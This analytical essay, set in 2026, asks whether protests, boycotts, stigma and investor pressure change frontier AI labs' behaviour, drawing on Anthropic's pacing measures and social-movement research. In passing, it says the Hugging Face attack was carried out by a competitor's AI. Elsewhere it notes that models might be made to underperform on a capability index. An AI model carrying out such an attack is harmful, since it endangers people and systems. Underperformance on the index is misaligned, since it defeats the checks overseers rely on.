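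The waiting period has a precise length, but it is less clear when it applies, since somebody has to decide which models advance the frontier. Anthropic has called it an experiment, so it could end the practice without breaking its word. The wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The announcement is only a few days old, so nobody can judge compliance yet.

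The six-week delay is better evidence of intent than a promise, because it is an action. Outsiders can't easily verify it, since they don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started, but evaluators inside the company might be able to.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how the November measures would affect when dangerous AI arrives. He compared them with the longer wait that Amodei proposed for legislation.

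| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay did much worse in his model, putting off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. All these figures are very uncertain, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But his reasoning about the pretraining delay is sound, because a lab that postpones one training run while its researchers keep improving their methods will start that run with better methods.

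Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose a lot of sales and a good part of its lead from a six-week delay that does very little to postpone dangerous AI. Those losses are relevant to judging whether Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but whether the measures are enough depends on their effect on the world, which so far seems small.

### Why did Anthropic act when it did?

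Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in September. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it took on more of the work of building its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Both things really happened, and both reasons are consistent with a sincere change of mind. He had also signed the July statement, so he was publicly interested in pacing before Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September.

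The timing is also consistent with pressure, because the essay came soon after the employees' statement and Coxon's resignation. A company whose business depends on a few hundred researchers can't ignore them for long. But the chief executive and several of his co-founders also signed the statement, so it wasn't simply a case of staff pushing a reluctant chief executive. The Hugging Face attack probably increased both the pressure on Anthropic and its leaders' own alarm, which makes the two even harder to separate.

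A sceptic could argue that Anthropic's safety commitments served its stock market listing. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the listing. A reputation for caution could appeal to some investors, as could a chief executive's warnings about the enormous power of his product. But the November measures came less than two weeks after the shares began trading, too late to help sell the offering. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the delayed run moved from November to January, so Anthropic probably decided on the delay before the essay came out, and perhaps before the campaign against its listing had got going.

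Parekh also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay. If investors were responding to the essay, they either didn't think the measures would cost much or thought the gain in reputation would cover the cost. One morning's share price is weak evidence, though, because other news could have moved it.

Anthropic's political stance does seem to hurt the company. In its October share filing, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Companies list nearly every imaginable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone would prove little. But Anthropic had already lost its Pentagon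 contract, and it said in the filing that it expected to continue its advocacy. A company acting only to protect its reputation would normally avoid making an enemy of the government.

The evidence that safety commitments are meant to head off regulation is mixed. Anthropic asks for binding laws, which counts against that explanation, but the content of its proposals has varied. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, and critics objected that it would override too much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise that wording and that the ideas in Amodei's pacing essay were too new for the draft (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should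 mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

The leak and the criticism probably made Anthropic's public position clearer. They may not have changed its leaders' beliefs, since Amodei had already publicly fought an attempt to block state AI laws in 2025. The text of the next bill that Anthropic circulates will be a better test than a sentence in an essay, because Anthropic gives up nothing by writing that sentence.

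Amodei treats reputation and sincere safety work as connected. In his second essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a lab can copy a safety measure purely to attract staff and still end up safer. The only evidence is his own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, and so mislead rival companies about what recruits care about.

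Conviction and pressure together probably explain Anthropic's measures better than image management alone, though image surely played some part. Under the promise-keeping model, the measures still seem to lack a reliable penalty for breaking promises. Embedded evaluators make it more likely that someone will catch Anthropic breaking a promise, but they can't impose consequences. Karpf makes this point about Amodei's comparison with supervisors inside banks, who have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish an unfavourable report, but Anthropic will face consequences only if its customers, staff and investors care enough to act on it.

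### Evidence from other industries

These cases can't show what a lab would have done without the pressure, because each involves one company, several things happened at once, and there is no similar lab that escaped the pressure for comparison. Well-known cases also tend to be the ones in which a company responded, since labs rarely announce that they have ignored a letter. The evidence that pressure worked is strongest when a company abandons a plan it had publicly defended and quickly does what its critics asked. OpenAI's reversals come closest to meeting that standard. Google's late report does not meet it, and Anthropic's pacing measures have too many plausible causes to be confidently attributed to pressure.

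Studies of other industries have had larger samples. *Keeping Up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 boycotts of American companies announced between 1990 and 2005. Companies made significantly more "prosocial claims", such as announcements of charity work or environmental programmes, after a boycott than before it. The increase was larger when the boycott got more media attention and when the company had a better reputation to protect.

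This is good evidence that companies respond to criticism with talk, often about their good deeds in general rather than the complaint itself. It provides little evidence about whether they also changed their conduct, because the study measured claims. Advocates should expect a lab to publish an essay about responsibility a week after a scandal whether or not the lab is changing.

Another study found that defensive gestures can have lasting effects. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that activists targeted repeatedly were more likely to adopt measures such as social responsibility reports and board committees on social issues. Companies with these measures were then more receptive to later activist demands. The researchers argue that managers adopt the measures to protect themselves, but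 that the measures then give outside monitors more information and some people inside the company a reason to listen.

Safety frameworks and embedded evaluators could work in the same way, even if a lab introduced them for its image. A METR employee working at Anthropic will keep asking questions after journalists stop covering the issue. But the companies in the study weren't targeted at random, and activists may have picked ones that were likely to give in. Even a receptive company can accept many demands for better reporting and still refuse one that would stop a profitable product.

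Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, studied how the threat of regulation affects companies' pollution. In their economic model, voters must spend time and money to organise for a new regulation. A company can cut pollution just enough that organising is no longer worthwhile, which costs it less than the regulation would. To test this, they compared toxic releases across American states between 1988 and 1992, using membership of conservation groups to measure how likely new rules were. Releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to such groups.

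The reductions were real, which is encouraging, but people in those states may also have differed in other ways, such as preferring to buy from cleaner companies. The theory also gives safety advocates a reason for caution, because a company that cuts pollution to avoid a law does only as much as it needs to, which may protect the public less than the law would have. In the model, everyone can still be better off because nobody has to pay for a political fight, but that is much less reassuring when the harm might be an irreversible catastrophe.

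Maxwell and colleagues' findings are compatible with King and Lenox's on Responsible Care. Companies seem to have cut pollution faster where their neighbours were organised enough to demand a law, but joining a voluntary programme with no penalties does not seem to have made them cut it faster.

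## Which kinds of public pressure work?

A crowd outside a lab does the company almost no harm by itself. People who lived near American chemical plants seem to have had influence because they could organise to push for a law. Campaigners against frontier labs also need to reach someone the company depends on, such as a customer, an investor, an employee or an official.

| Tactic | Who has to react | How it could change a decision | Usual weakness |
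|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Officials, journalists, the signatories' colleagues | Executives learn that people they respect object | Ignoring a letter is as cheap as signing one |
| Scorecard | Business customers, recruits | A lab wants to outrank its rivals | A lab can improve its paperwork instead |
| March | Politicians, the press | Politicians see votes in restraining AI | A small crowd suggests there are few votes |
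| Consumer boycott | Individual users | The lab loses subscriptions | Users switch to another frontier lab |
| Customer campaign | Companies that buy AI | A big buyer makes safety a condition of its contract | Buyers care more about price and quality |
| Shareholder campaign | Investors | Investors question directors or vote against them | Founders often control the votes |
| Occupation | Staff, police, the press | Disruption makes it expensive to carry on | Labs sell online, so a blocked door costs them little |
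| Hunger strike | Executives, staff, the press | Executives want to avoid guilt and bad publicity | Giving in may invite the next strike |

An open letter's recipient can matter more than the number of signatures. The 2023 pause letter had many signatures, but the labs were free to ignore it. The 2025 letter about OpenAI's restructuring went to officials with legal power over the company.

Shareholder campaigns can embarrass the directors of Meta and of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but other investors can't remove those directors because the founders hold special shares that carry most of the votes.

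Business customers are a more promising target than individual subscribers. Suppose a bank pays a lab $30 a month for each of 50,000 employees, while individuals pay $20 a month (both prices are invented). The bank's contract is worth $18 million a year, as much as 75,000 individual subscriptions. Campaigners would probably find it easier to persuade one bank to demand outside testing than 75,000 people to cancel.

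Consumers can still move quickly when they have an alternative. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its own Pentagon contract. A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to cancel ChatGPT. TechCrunch reported that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day. Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance.

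Employees and civil liberties lawyers objected too, so the boycott doesn't deserve all the credit. Many who left moved to Claude. A boycott like this can punish one lab for behaving worse than another, but it does nothing to slow the field, because the money goes to a different frontier lab.

### Protests since 2023

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most powerful AI, began in the Netherlands in spring 2023. Its first protest, in Brussels that May, drew a handful of people. A year later supporters demonstrated in more than a dozen cities, though only about twenty turned out in London.

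Protests in San Francisco had grown by 2026. Futurism reported that nearly 200 people attended a protest that the group Stop the AI Race organised outside Anthropic in March. In July, hundreds marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*).

| Date | Action | Main demand | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes in San Francisco and London | Stop developing frontier AI | Three people |
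| March 2026 | Rally outside Anthropic | Amodei should publicly commit to a pause | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | March past three labs in San Francisco | End the race to build the most powerful AI | Hundreds |
| 10 August 2026 | Occupation of the lobby below OpenAI's Washington office | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" | Over 30, with 13 arrests |
| 20 October 2026 | National walkout | Freeze AI development until Congress sets rules | 50 cities and campuses, about two dozen people in San Francisco |
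| 19 November 2026 | "Ban RSI" rally outside Anthropic | Stop using ever stronger AI to build AI | Over 100, with four arrests |
| From 23 November 2026 | Hunger strike outside Anthropic | Any one of eight conditions | One person, joined by a second for a planned four days |

No lab has announced that it was meeting any of these demands. Protesters have been much better at getting coverage, but some of that coverage was about other problems with AI.

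*Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the August occupation, in which students held signs that read "OpenAI bought my Senator" until police cleared the lobby after two hours. The climate group Sunrise Movement organised the protest with QuitGPT. One student organiser talked about jobs, drinking water and money in politics, and OpenAI could have satisfied her on all three without making its models less likely to cause a catastrophe.

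The October walkout also had a broad base. Irreplaceable, the non-profit behind it, started in August with founders from climate groups, civil rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Such alliances can reach far more people than safety advocates could alone, but a politician trying to please them may pick whichever demand is easiest to meet.

### The Ban RSI rally

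The demand on 19 November was much more specific. Ban RSI, the campaign behind the rally, wants to prohibit large AI companies from using any AI more powerful than today's for AI research, except for work that clearly makes AI safer and not stronger. New models would need safeguards against such use even inside the company, similar to their current safeguards against hacking. Testers would try to break these safeguards. The campaign would prefer an international treaty, but in the meantime it wants each lab to announce a plan with steps that outsiders can verify.

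The campaign says this would let AI progress continue at its current pace without letting it speed up. That makes it easier for a lab to accept than a full pause. It is also harder to check, because outsiders can't see which model an engineer is using. The campaign suggests defining "today's level" partly by a capability index, and acknowledges that companies might make their models underperform on it.

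More than 100 people, including the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of its IPO (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*). Around noon, dozens of demonstrators sat or stood in the company's doorway, and police began making arrests at about 2:30 (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*). A police lieutenant said the four people arrested would each get a ticket and a court date. One of the four was Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the direct action group Stop AI (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

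The organisers wanted the news about Anthropic's share sale to cover the danger of AI as well as its profitability. They had some success. Their website lists coverage in seven outlets, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Guardian, which is a lot for a gathering of a hundred people.

Eleven days later Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using new models for AI research. The protesters wanted to ban this activity, and the policy only delays it. Amodei had been arguing for slower development since September, so there is little reason to credit the rally. Some advocates thought the rally had been too friendly to Anthropic.

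A separate protest took place that morning outside the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) lists nine groups behind it, including Climate Defiance and the city's Democratic Socialists. Police arrested at least four people who tried to block the door. The protesters' main complaints were that pension funds would lose money when an AI bubble burst, and that the American military was using Claude (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*). Readers who saw only "Anthropic protesters arrested" would not have known that the two sets of protesters wanted different things.

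Blocking a business's entrance works best when its customers use that entrance. In 1960 Black students and their supporters in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat at a Woolworth's lunch counter that refused to serve them. One manager reported that the protests cost the store about $200,000 and halved its profits for the year, and Woolworth's eventually agreed to integrate. Anthropic's customers reach Claude over the internet and its staff can work from home, so the sit-in on Howard Street put no comparable economic pressure on the company, though it did get the rally into the news.

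### Hunger strikes

The September 2025 hunger strikes began when Reichstadter sat down outside Anthropic and stopped eating. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that he was taking vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. He had asked Amodei in a letter to stop developing frontier AI. Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days without getting what he wanted. A parallel strike outside Google DeepMind in London had already ended by then.

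A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with safety advocates, had predicted that the strike couldn't force Anthropic to do anything and would probably attract attention only from people who already agreed. The strikes didn't get Anthropic or any other company to act, but several national publications covered them, so the prediction about attention was too pessimistic. Reichstadter also inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former safety researcher, to start the strike in London, and Trazzi later helped organise the March 2026 rally.

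Elliot Callender, who is 22, began posting daily updates from outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end his strike:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
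- Countries ratify a treaty that halts further AI development.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States.
- Callender decides that he could spend his time better on something else, such as improving human cognition.
- Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
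- His health falls below limits he has set for himself.

Anthropic could meet only the first two demands by itself, and the second would end its business, so the warning is the realistic one. The company has already told investors that advanced AI might pose existential risks, and Callender is asking it to tell its users something similar, much more bluntly. The warning would also have to mention the Hugging Face attack, which a competitor's AI carried out. If Anthropic agreed, Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI.

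*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes a hunger striker explaining his strategy, which is that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days. But bad press only works if it reaches people whose opinion affects the company, and reporters may lose interest long before day 40. Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Davis asked about the protest for *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026).

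According to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day. He had won coverage but none of his conditions. A long fast can permanently injure or kill someone, and nothing so far suggests that a lab will give in to one. Advocates shouldn't encourage anybody to try it.

### Do protests hurt a company's shares?

Anthropic's listing gives campaigners a new audience, because investors can now sell its shares in response to bad news. Two sociologists looked for such an effect in 342 protests against listed American companies that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. They used 239 earlier days of trading to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, and then calculated how far the shares departed from that pattern around the protest:

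abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and b is how strongly the share follows the market. The researchers added up these daily differences from 20 trading days before each protest to five days after it. They started before the protest because investors often hear about one in advance.

On average the shares did about 1% worse than expected. When the researchers removed protests that coincided with other big company news, the shortfall was only 0.4%. Some kinds of protest went with larger falls than others:

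| Feature of the protest | Associated change in the company's abnormal return |
|---|---|
| About workers' issues | 4 percentage points lower |
| About consumers' issues | 5.5 points lower |
| Lasted several days | 3.8 points lower |
| Each extra paragraph in The New York Times | 0.1 points lower |
| Bigger crowd, more groups or a boycott | No clear effect |

Companies that had already received a lot of press coverage lost less, probably because investors learned little from a protest. That is bad news for people protesting against frontier labs, which are among the most closely watched companies in the world. Anthropic had even described the risk of catastrophe in its share prospectus, so investors are unlikely to learn about it from a protest.

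On the day of the two November protests, Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17, about 17% above the $83 at which the company had sold them. The protests may still have affected the price, since nobody knows what it would have been without them. The sociologists' method can't measure that effect, because it needs a trading history and a newly listed company has none. The shares also fell 13% between their first trade and the close, so an effect of 1% would have been very hard to notice.

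The study measured share prices, not whether companies gave in. Its most useful finding for safety advocates may be that investors reacted most to protests about workers and consumers, the people a company most needs to keep. At a frontier lab, the equivalent is the research staff. Coxon's appearance at the rally may therefore have worried investors more than another hundred protesters would have, though nobody has tested this.

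### Radical tactics and moderate neighbours

Some activists hope that blocking doors will at least make the rest of the movement look reasonable. A movement's confrontational wing can increase or decrease support for its moderate wing, which is called the radical flank effect.

The radical groups themselves usually lose public support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protests by movements including animal rights activists, opponents of Donald Trump and opponents of abortion. Participants were less willing to support a movement when its members blocked roads or vandalised property than when they protested mildly. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less. Participants thought the extreme actions were immoral and identified less with the people who took them. These reactions were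 largely independent of participants' earlier views.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. It reports two experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants first read about an activist group whose tactics and goals the researchers varied. In the animal rights experiment, for example, the group either held peaceful marches or blocked offices and threw blood and entrails on meat trucks. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

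| Support for the moderate group | After reading about peaceful tactics | After reading about radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate experiment (different scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

Support for the moderate group rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment, a small effect. Radical tactics made the moderate group look less extreme by comparison, and people identified with it more. A radical goal alone, such as ending all human use of animals, didn't increase support for the moderates. The radical group lost much more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group was 2.99 when it used radical tactics and 3.94 when it didn't.

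Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may favour a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. In real life, people may hear about the groups months apart, and opponents will try to blame the moderates for what the radicals did. But a field study found a similar result. After the British group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022, support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The researchers surveyed the same people before and after the blockade, but had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about it.

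For AI, this means Stop AI's sit-ins could slightly help the quieter organisations that talk to legislators, provided the public can tell them apart. That was difficult on 19 November, because the sit-in happened at the same building and on the same afternoon as the rally, and several headlines put the arrests first. Moderates who want the benefit of a radical flank should hold their events on a different day, or at least say clearly which actions they didn't organise.

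PauseAI has a radical goal but uses conventional tactics, such as marches and letters to lawmakers. If the experiments' finding about goals carries over to AI, PauseAI's demand for a global halt won't make a modest testing law look more reasonable just by being more extreme. The demand may still help in bargaining, because a company that fears a ban has a reason to accept a testing law, but the experiments measured public opinion and didn't test this.

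### Lessons from the campaign for cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have a much better record of winning concessions from companies. Since about 2015, they have persuaded well over a thousand food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that run these campaigns, reports that companies have fulfilled roughly nine in ten of the pledges due by 2023.

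That figure comes from the campaigners, relies heavily on company reports, and hides some large failures. The American supermarket chain Kroger promised to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, but later changed its goal to about 70% by 2030. Several American states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some companies would have had to change anyway. Still, the share of American laying hens living outside cages can be counted directly, and it was about 40% in 2024, several times the share a decade earlier.

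The campaigners usually asked one company at a time to make one change by a deadline. They warned the company privately before attacking it publicly, and stopped as soon as it agreed. Each company that signed made those that hadn't look worse. The change was also cheap, because eggs are a small part of what a restaurant or hotel spends.

A frontier lab can meet some demands and stay in business, such as publishing a safety report on the day it releases a model or giving an outside evaluator two more weeks. Outsiders can also see whether it has complied. Asking a lab to stop training more capable models is closer to asking an egg farm to stop producing eggs, and even a clever campaign won't make that cheap for the lab.

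The egg campaigners also targeted the companies that bought eggs more than the farmers who produced them. McDonald's has a famous brand to protect and can change suppliers, while most people couldn't name an egg farm. The labs' biggest business customers are in a similar position. A bank or hospital chain could refuse to buy any model that lacks an independent safety assessment, and the labs would then compete to provide one. Nobody has yet campaigned for this on a large scale, even though much effort has gone into protests outside the labs' offices.

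The comparison has two serious limits. Shoppers can buy eggs from many farms, while a company that wants the most capable AI has only a handful of suppliers and may accept whatever terms they offer. The labs' investors are also willing to fund enormous losses in the hope of much larger profits, so they won't be frightened if a lab loses a few customers for a quarter. Campaigners will probably do best with demands that cost a lab little and that at least one rival already meets.

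### Is the public worried enough to matter?

Most Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Poll respondents can say they are worried about AI without weighing it against their other concerns. A person can be somewhat concerned about extinction but much more concerned about rent, and vote based on rent. In 2025, hardly anyone named AI when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. AI has become far more prominent since then, so the number has probably risen, but politicians will want to know whether a candidate can lose a seat over it. Asking people to rank AI against jobs, prices and healthcare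 is much more informative than asking whether they are worried about it.

Worry hasn't stopped people from using AI products. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from over 800 million a year earlier, despite QuitGPT and the Hugging Face attack. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may reasonably conclude that cancelling one subscription won't make it safer, just as many people who support a carbon tax still drive to work.

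Attendance at protests is low as well. Two dozen people joined the October walkout in San Francisco, a city of about 800,000. The walkout was on a Tuesday, and the July march, held on a Saturday, drew far more people. But even hundreds of marchers are a tiny share of the people who tell pollsters they are concerned.

Public opinion therefore seems more useful for passing a law than for starting a boycott. A voter only has to tick a box, and pays nothing extra if every lab must follow the same rule. Ban RSI seems to agree, since it is holding its next rally on 7 December at the state capitol in Sacramento. Callender has also asked Californians to ring the governor's office and request a special legislative session on recursive self-improvement.

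### Polarisation, defensiveness and violence

Critics of public pressure worry that AI could become a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States. The AP-NORC poll suggests that this hasn't happened yet. But many of the organisations joining AI protests are left-wing, and a Republican who agrees with 64% of the country may not want to protest alongside the Democratic Socialists. Advocates can reduce the risk by also organising with churches, parents' groups and conservatives, but they can't eliminate it because they don't control which party's politicians take up the issue first.

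An OpenAI employee wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he feared campaigning for a pause would make members of the safety movement invested in pessimism and hostile to useful research, much as some environmentalists came to oppose nuclear power and carbon capture. One reader replied that environmental campaigners had also built broad coalitions and helped move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Another suggested that people could adopt activists' true beliefs and reject the false ones. That is good advice, but it is hard to follow in a movement that needs a short slogan, because such a movement will tend to reward people who sound certain.

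Pressure might also make the companies more defensive. Executives who feel under attack may share less with outsiders, and staff may stop listening to protesters who shout at them as they arrive at work. There is little sign of this so far. Anthropic gave outside evaluators more access in October 2026, after more than a year of protests outside its offices. The protests may still have made individual employees less sympathetic, but nobody seems to have surveyed them systematically.

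The risk of violence is the most serious objection. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after an apparent threat from a man who had been involved with Stop AI. The group said it had already cut ties with him and warned the police. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about AI causing human extinction. He had also posted in the online chat of PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

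Campaigners can fairly reply that they didn't invent the idea that AI might kill everyone. The heads of the labs have said it too, and a disturbed person could read it in a newspaper. Peaceful organisations may also give frightened people something better to do, and their members are well placed to notice when someone starts talking about weapons, as members of Stop AI did. But a group that tells many people that a few named executives are about to kill their families has to expect some listeners to take it literally. It can at least repeat its commitment to non-violence at every event, keep protests away from people's homes and report threats early.

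Violence would also be a terrible strategy. It would frighten the employees who are most likely to speak out and shift legislators' attention from protecting the public to protecting the labs. In experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, even blocking a road reduced support for a movement.

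## Should capabilities work be stigmatised?

Stigma works through people an engineer already knows, such as her parents, an old professor or a friend who stops asking about her job, whereas most protesters outside a lab are strangers to the people inside. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, thinks stigma is the public's main power over frontier labs.

### Miller's argument

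Miller made his case in 2023 in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, which he wrote for a contest about how soon AGI would arrive. He thought forecasters focused on technical difficulty and assumed the field would keep getting more talent and money. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and violent misuse to turn people against the technology, and their disgust to then spread from the labs to anyone who dealt with them.

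His argument has four steps:

1. Moral disapproval can spread faster than countries can pass laws or negotiate treaties.
2. It drives away recruits and investors, and it takes away a field's prestige.
3. AI development depends on talent, money and status.
4. Strong enough disapproval would therefore slow AI development.

Miller imagined AI researchers losing friends, partners and even landlords. Ethical investors would sell their shares, and suppliers of chips, cloud computing and legal advice would turn the labs away. He thought stigma would support law rather than replace it, because police and officials enforce a rule more willingly when they think breaking it is wicked, and countries find it easier to ban something that their citizens already find repugnant.

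In 2023 he forecast all this but took no position on whether the backlash would be good. By September 2025 he was calling for it. He told the National Conservatism conference, a gathering of the American right, that AI developers were "betrayers of our species". He argues that a decade of polite conversation between safety advocates and labs has failed to stop the race. He also thinks advocates who refuse to condemn anyone lose credibility. Parents get angry when somebody endangers their children, he reasons, so an audience that sees no anger will assume there is no threat.

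He is probably right that calm can look like insincerity. But doctors convinced most people that cigarettes cause cancer without denouncing everyone who worked in a cigarette factory.

### Would stigma slow the labs down?

Stigma forms quickly when people already find something disgusting. In 1997, less than two weeks after news broke of Dolly the cloned sheep, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. The government moved about as quickly as public opinion did, so this example doesn't show that stigma works faster than law. Disapproval that campaigners must build from nothing takes much longer. Researchers published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, but 42% of American adults still smoked in 1965, and the share did not halve until about 2005.

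Disapproval of AI is starting from a higher level than disapproval of tobacco did, since most Americans already think the technology is developing too fast. But many of them also use it, and people who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks are unlikely to shun a relative for working on it.

Talent is expensive, and the labs can afford it. OpenAI's British company employed an average of 110 people in 2025, at a cost of about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The average cost per employee was £1.1 million the year before, and most of the 2025 total came as shares (BriefTea, *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*).

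In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the Cornell economist Robert Frank tried to measure how much extra pay people want for morally doubtful work. He asked students whether they would rather write advertisements for Camel cigarettes or for the American Cancer Society at the same salary. Nearly nine in ten chose the charity. To switch to Camel, they wanted an average of about $24,000 more on a salary of $30,000, a premium of roughly 80%. Graduates who need the money might accept less than students say they would in a hypothetical choice. Even if the students' answers were accurate, OpenAI's British staff received a larger percentage increase in a single year, without any stigma to compensate for.

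By the same calculation, if stigma forced Anthropic to pay every employee an extra $1 million a year, it would cost the company about $5 billion a year, or 6% of what it raised in its share sale. This assumes a staff of roughly 5,000, an estimate based on Anthropic's revenue per employee of $6.6 million (Fried, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, 2026) and the $33.24 billion it took in during the first nine months of 2026 (Xinhua, *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO*, 2026).

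American oil production reached a record in 2023, even though the number of American undergraduates studying petroleum engineering had fallen by about 75% since 2014. A crash in the oil price explains at least part of that fall, and distaste for the industry may explain some of the rest. A frontier lab depends more on new ideas than an oil company does, so losing its best recruits would probably hurt it more. But losing them will matter less as labs hand more of their research over to AI.

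**Money** looks even harder to cut off. Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers paid more than the $70 to $78 a share the company first suggested, even though they had been warned about public anger. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* reported before the sale that the prospectus would acknowledge it. The company already had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

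Stigma can still raise a company's cost of capital. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared American alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares with those of similar companies between 1965 and 2006. The "sin" shares returned about three percentage points more a year, probably because pension funds and other cautious institutions avoid them, which lowers their prices and raises buyers' returns. On $81.3 billion, three percentage points is about $2.4 billion a year, which Anthropic would notice but could easily survive.

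Anthropic's weak point is its dependence on a few large companies. Fried reports that it has committed $637 billion to computing, while many of its customers pay by use and could leave. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and nearly half of its first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those three were too ashamed to deal with Anthropic, it would be in serious trouble. But they also own shares in Anthropic and build AI themselves, so they would first have to accept that their own work is shameful.

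Status may be a better lever than pay, as the Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith suggested. But one of Miller's critics pointed out that AI developers live mainly among other developers and technology enthusiasts, who aren't going to ostracise them. Employees with friends in the safety movement would feel the stigma most, and advocates have the most to lose by driving them away.

Mild disapproval would probably make hiring a little harder and put off some good recruits. Only something close to general public disgust would deprive a lab of people and money, and by then legislators would probably be acting as well.

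### Who should be the target?

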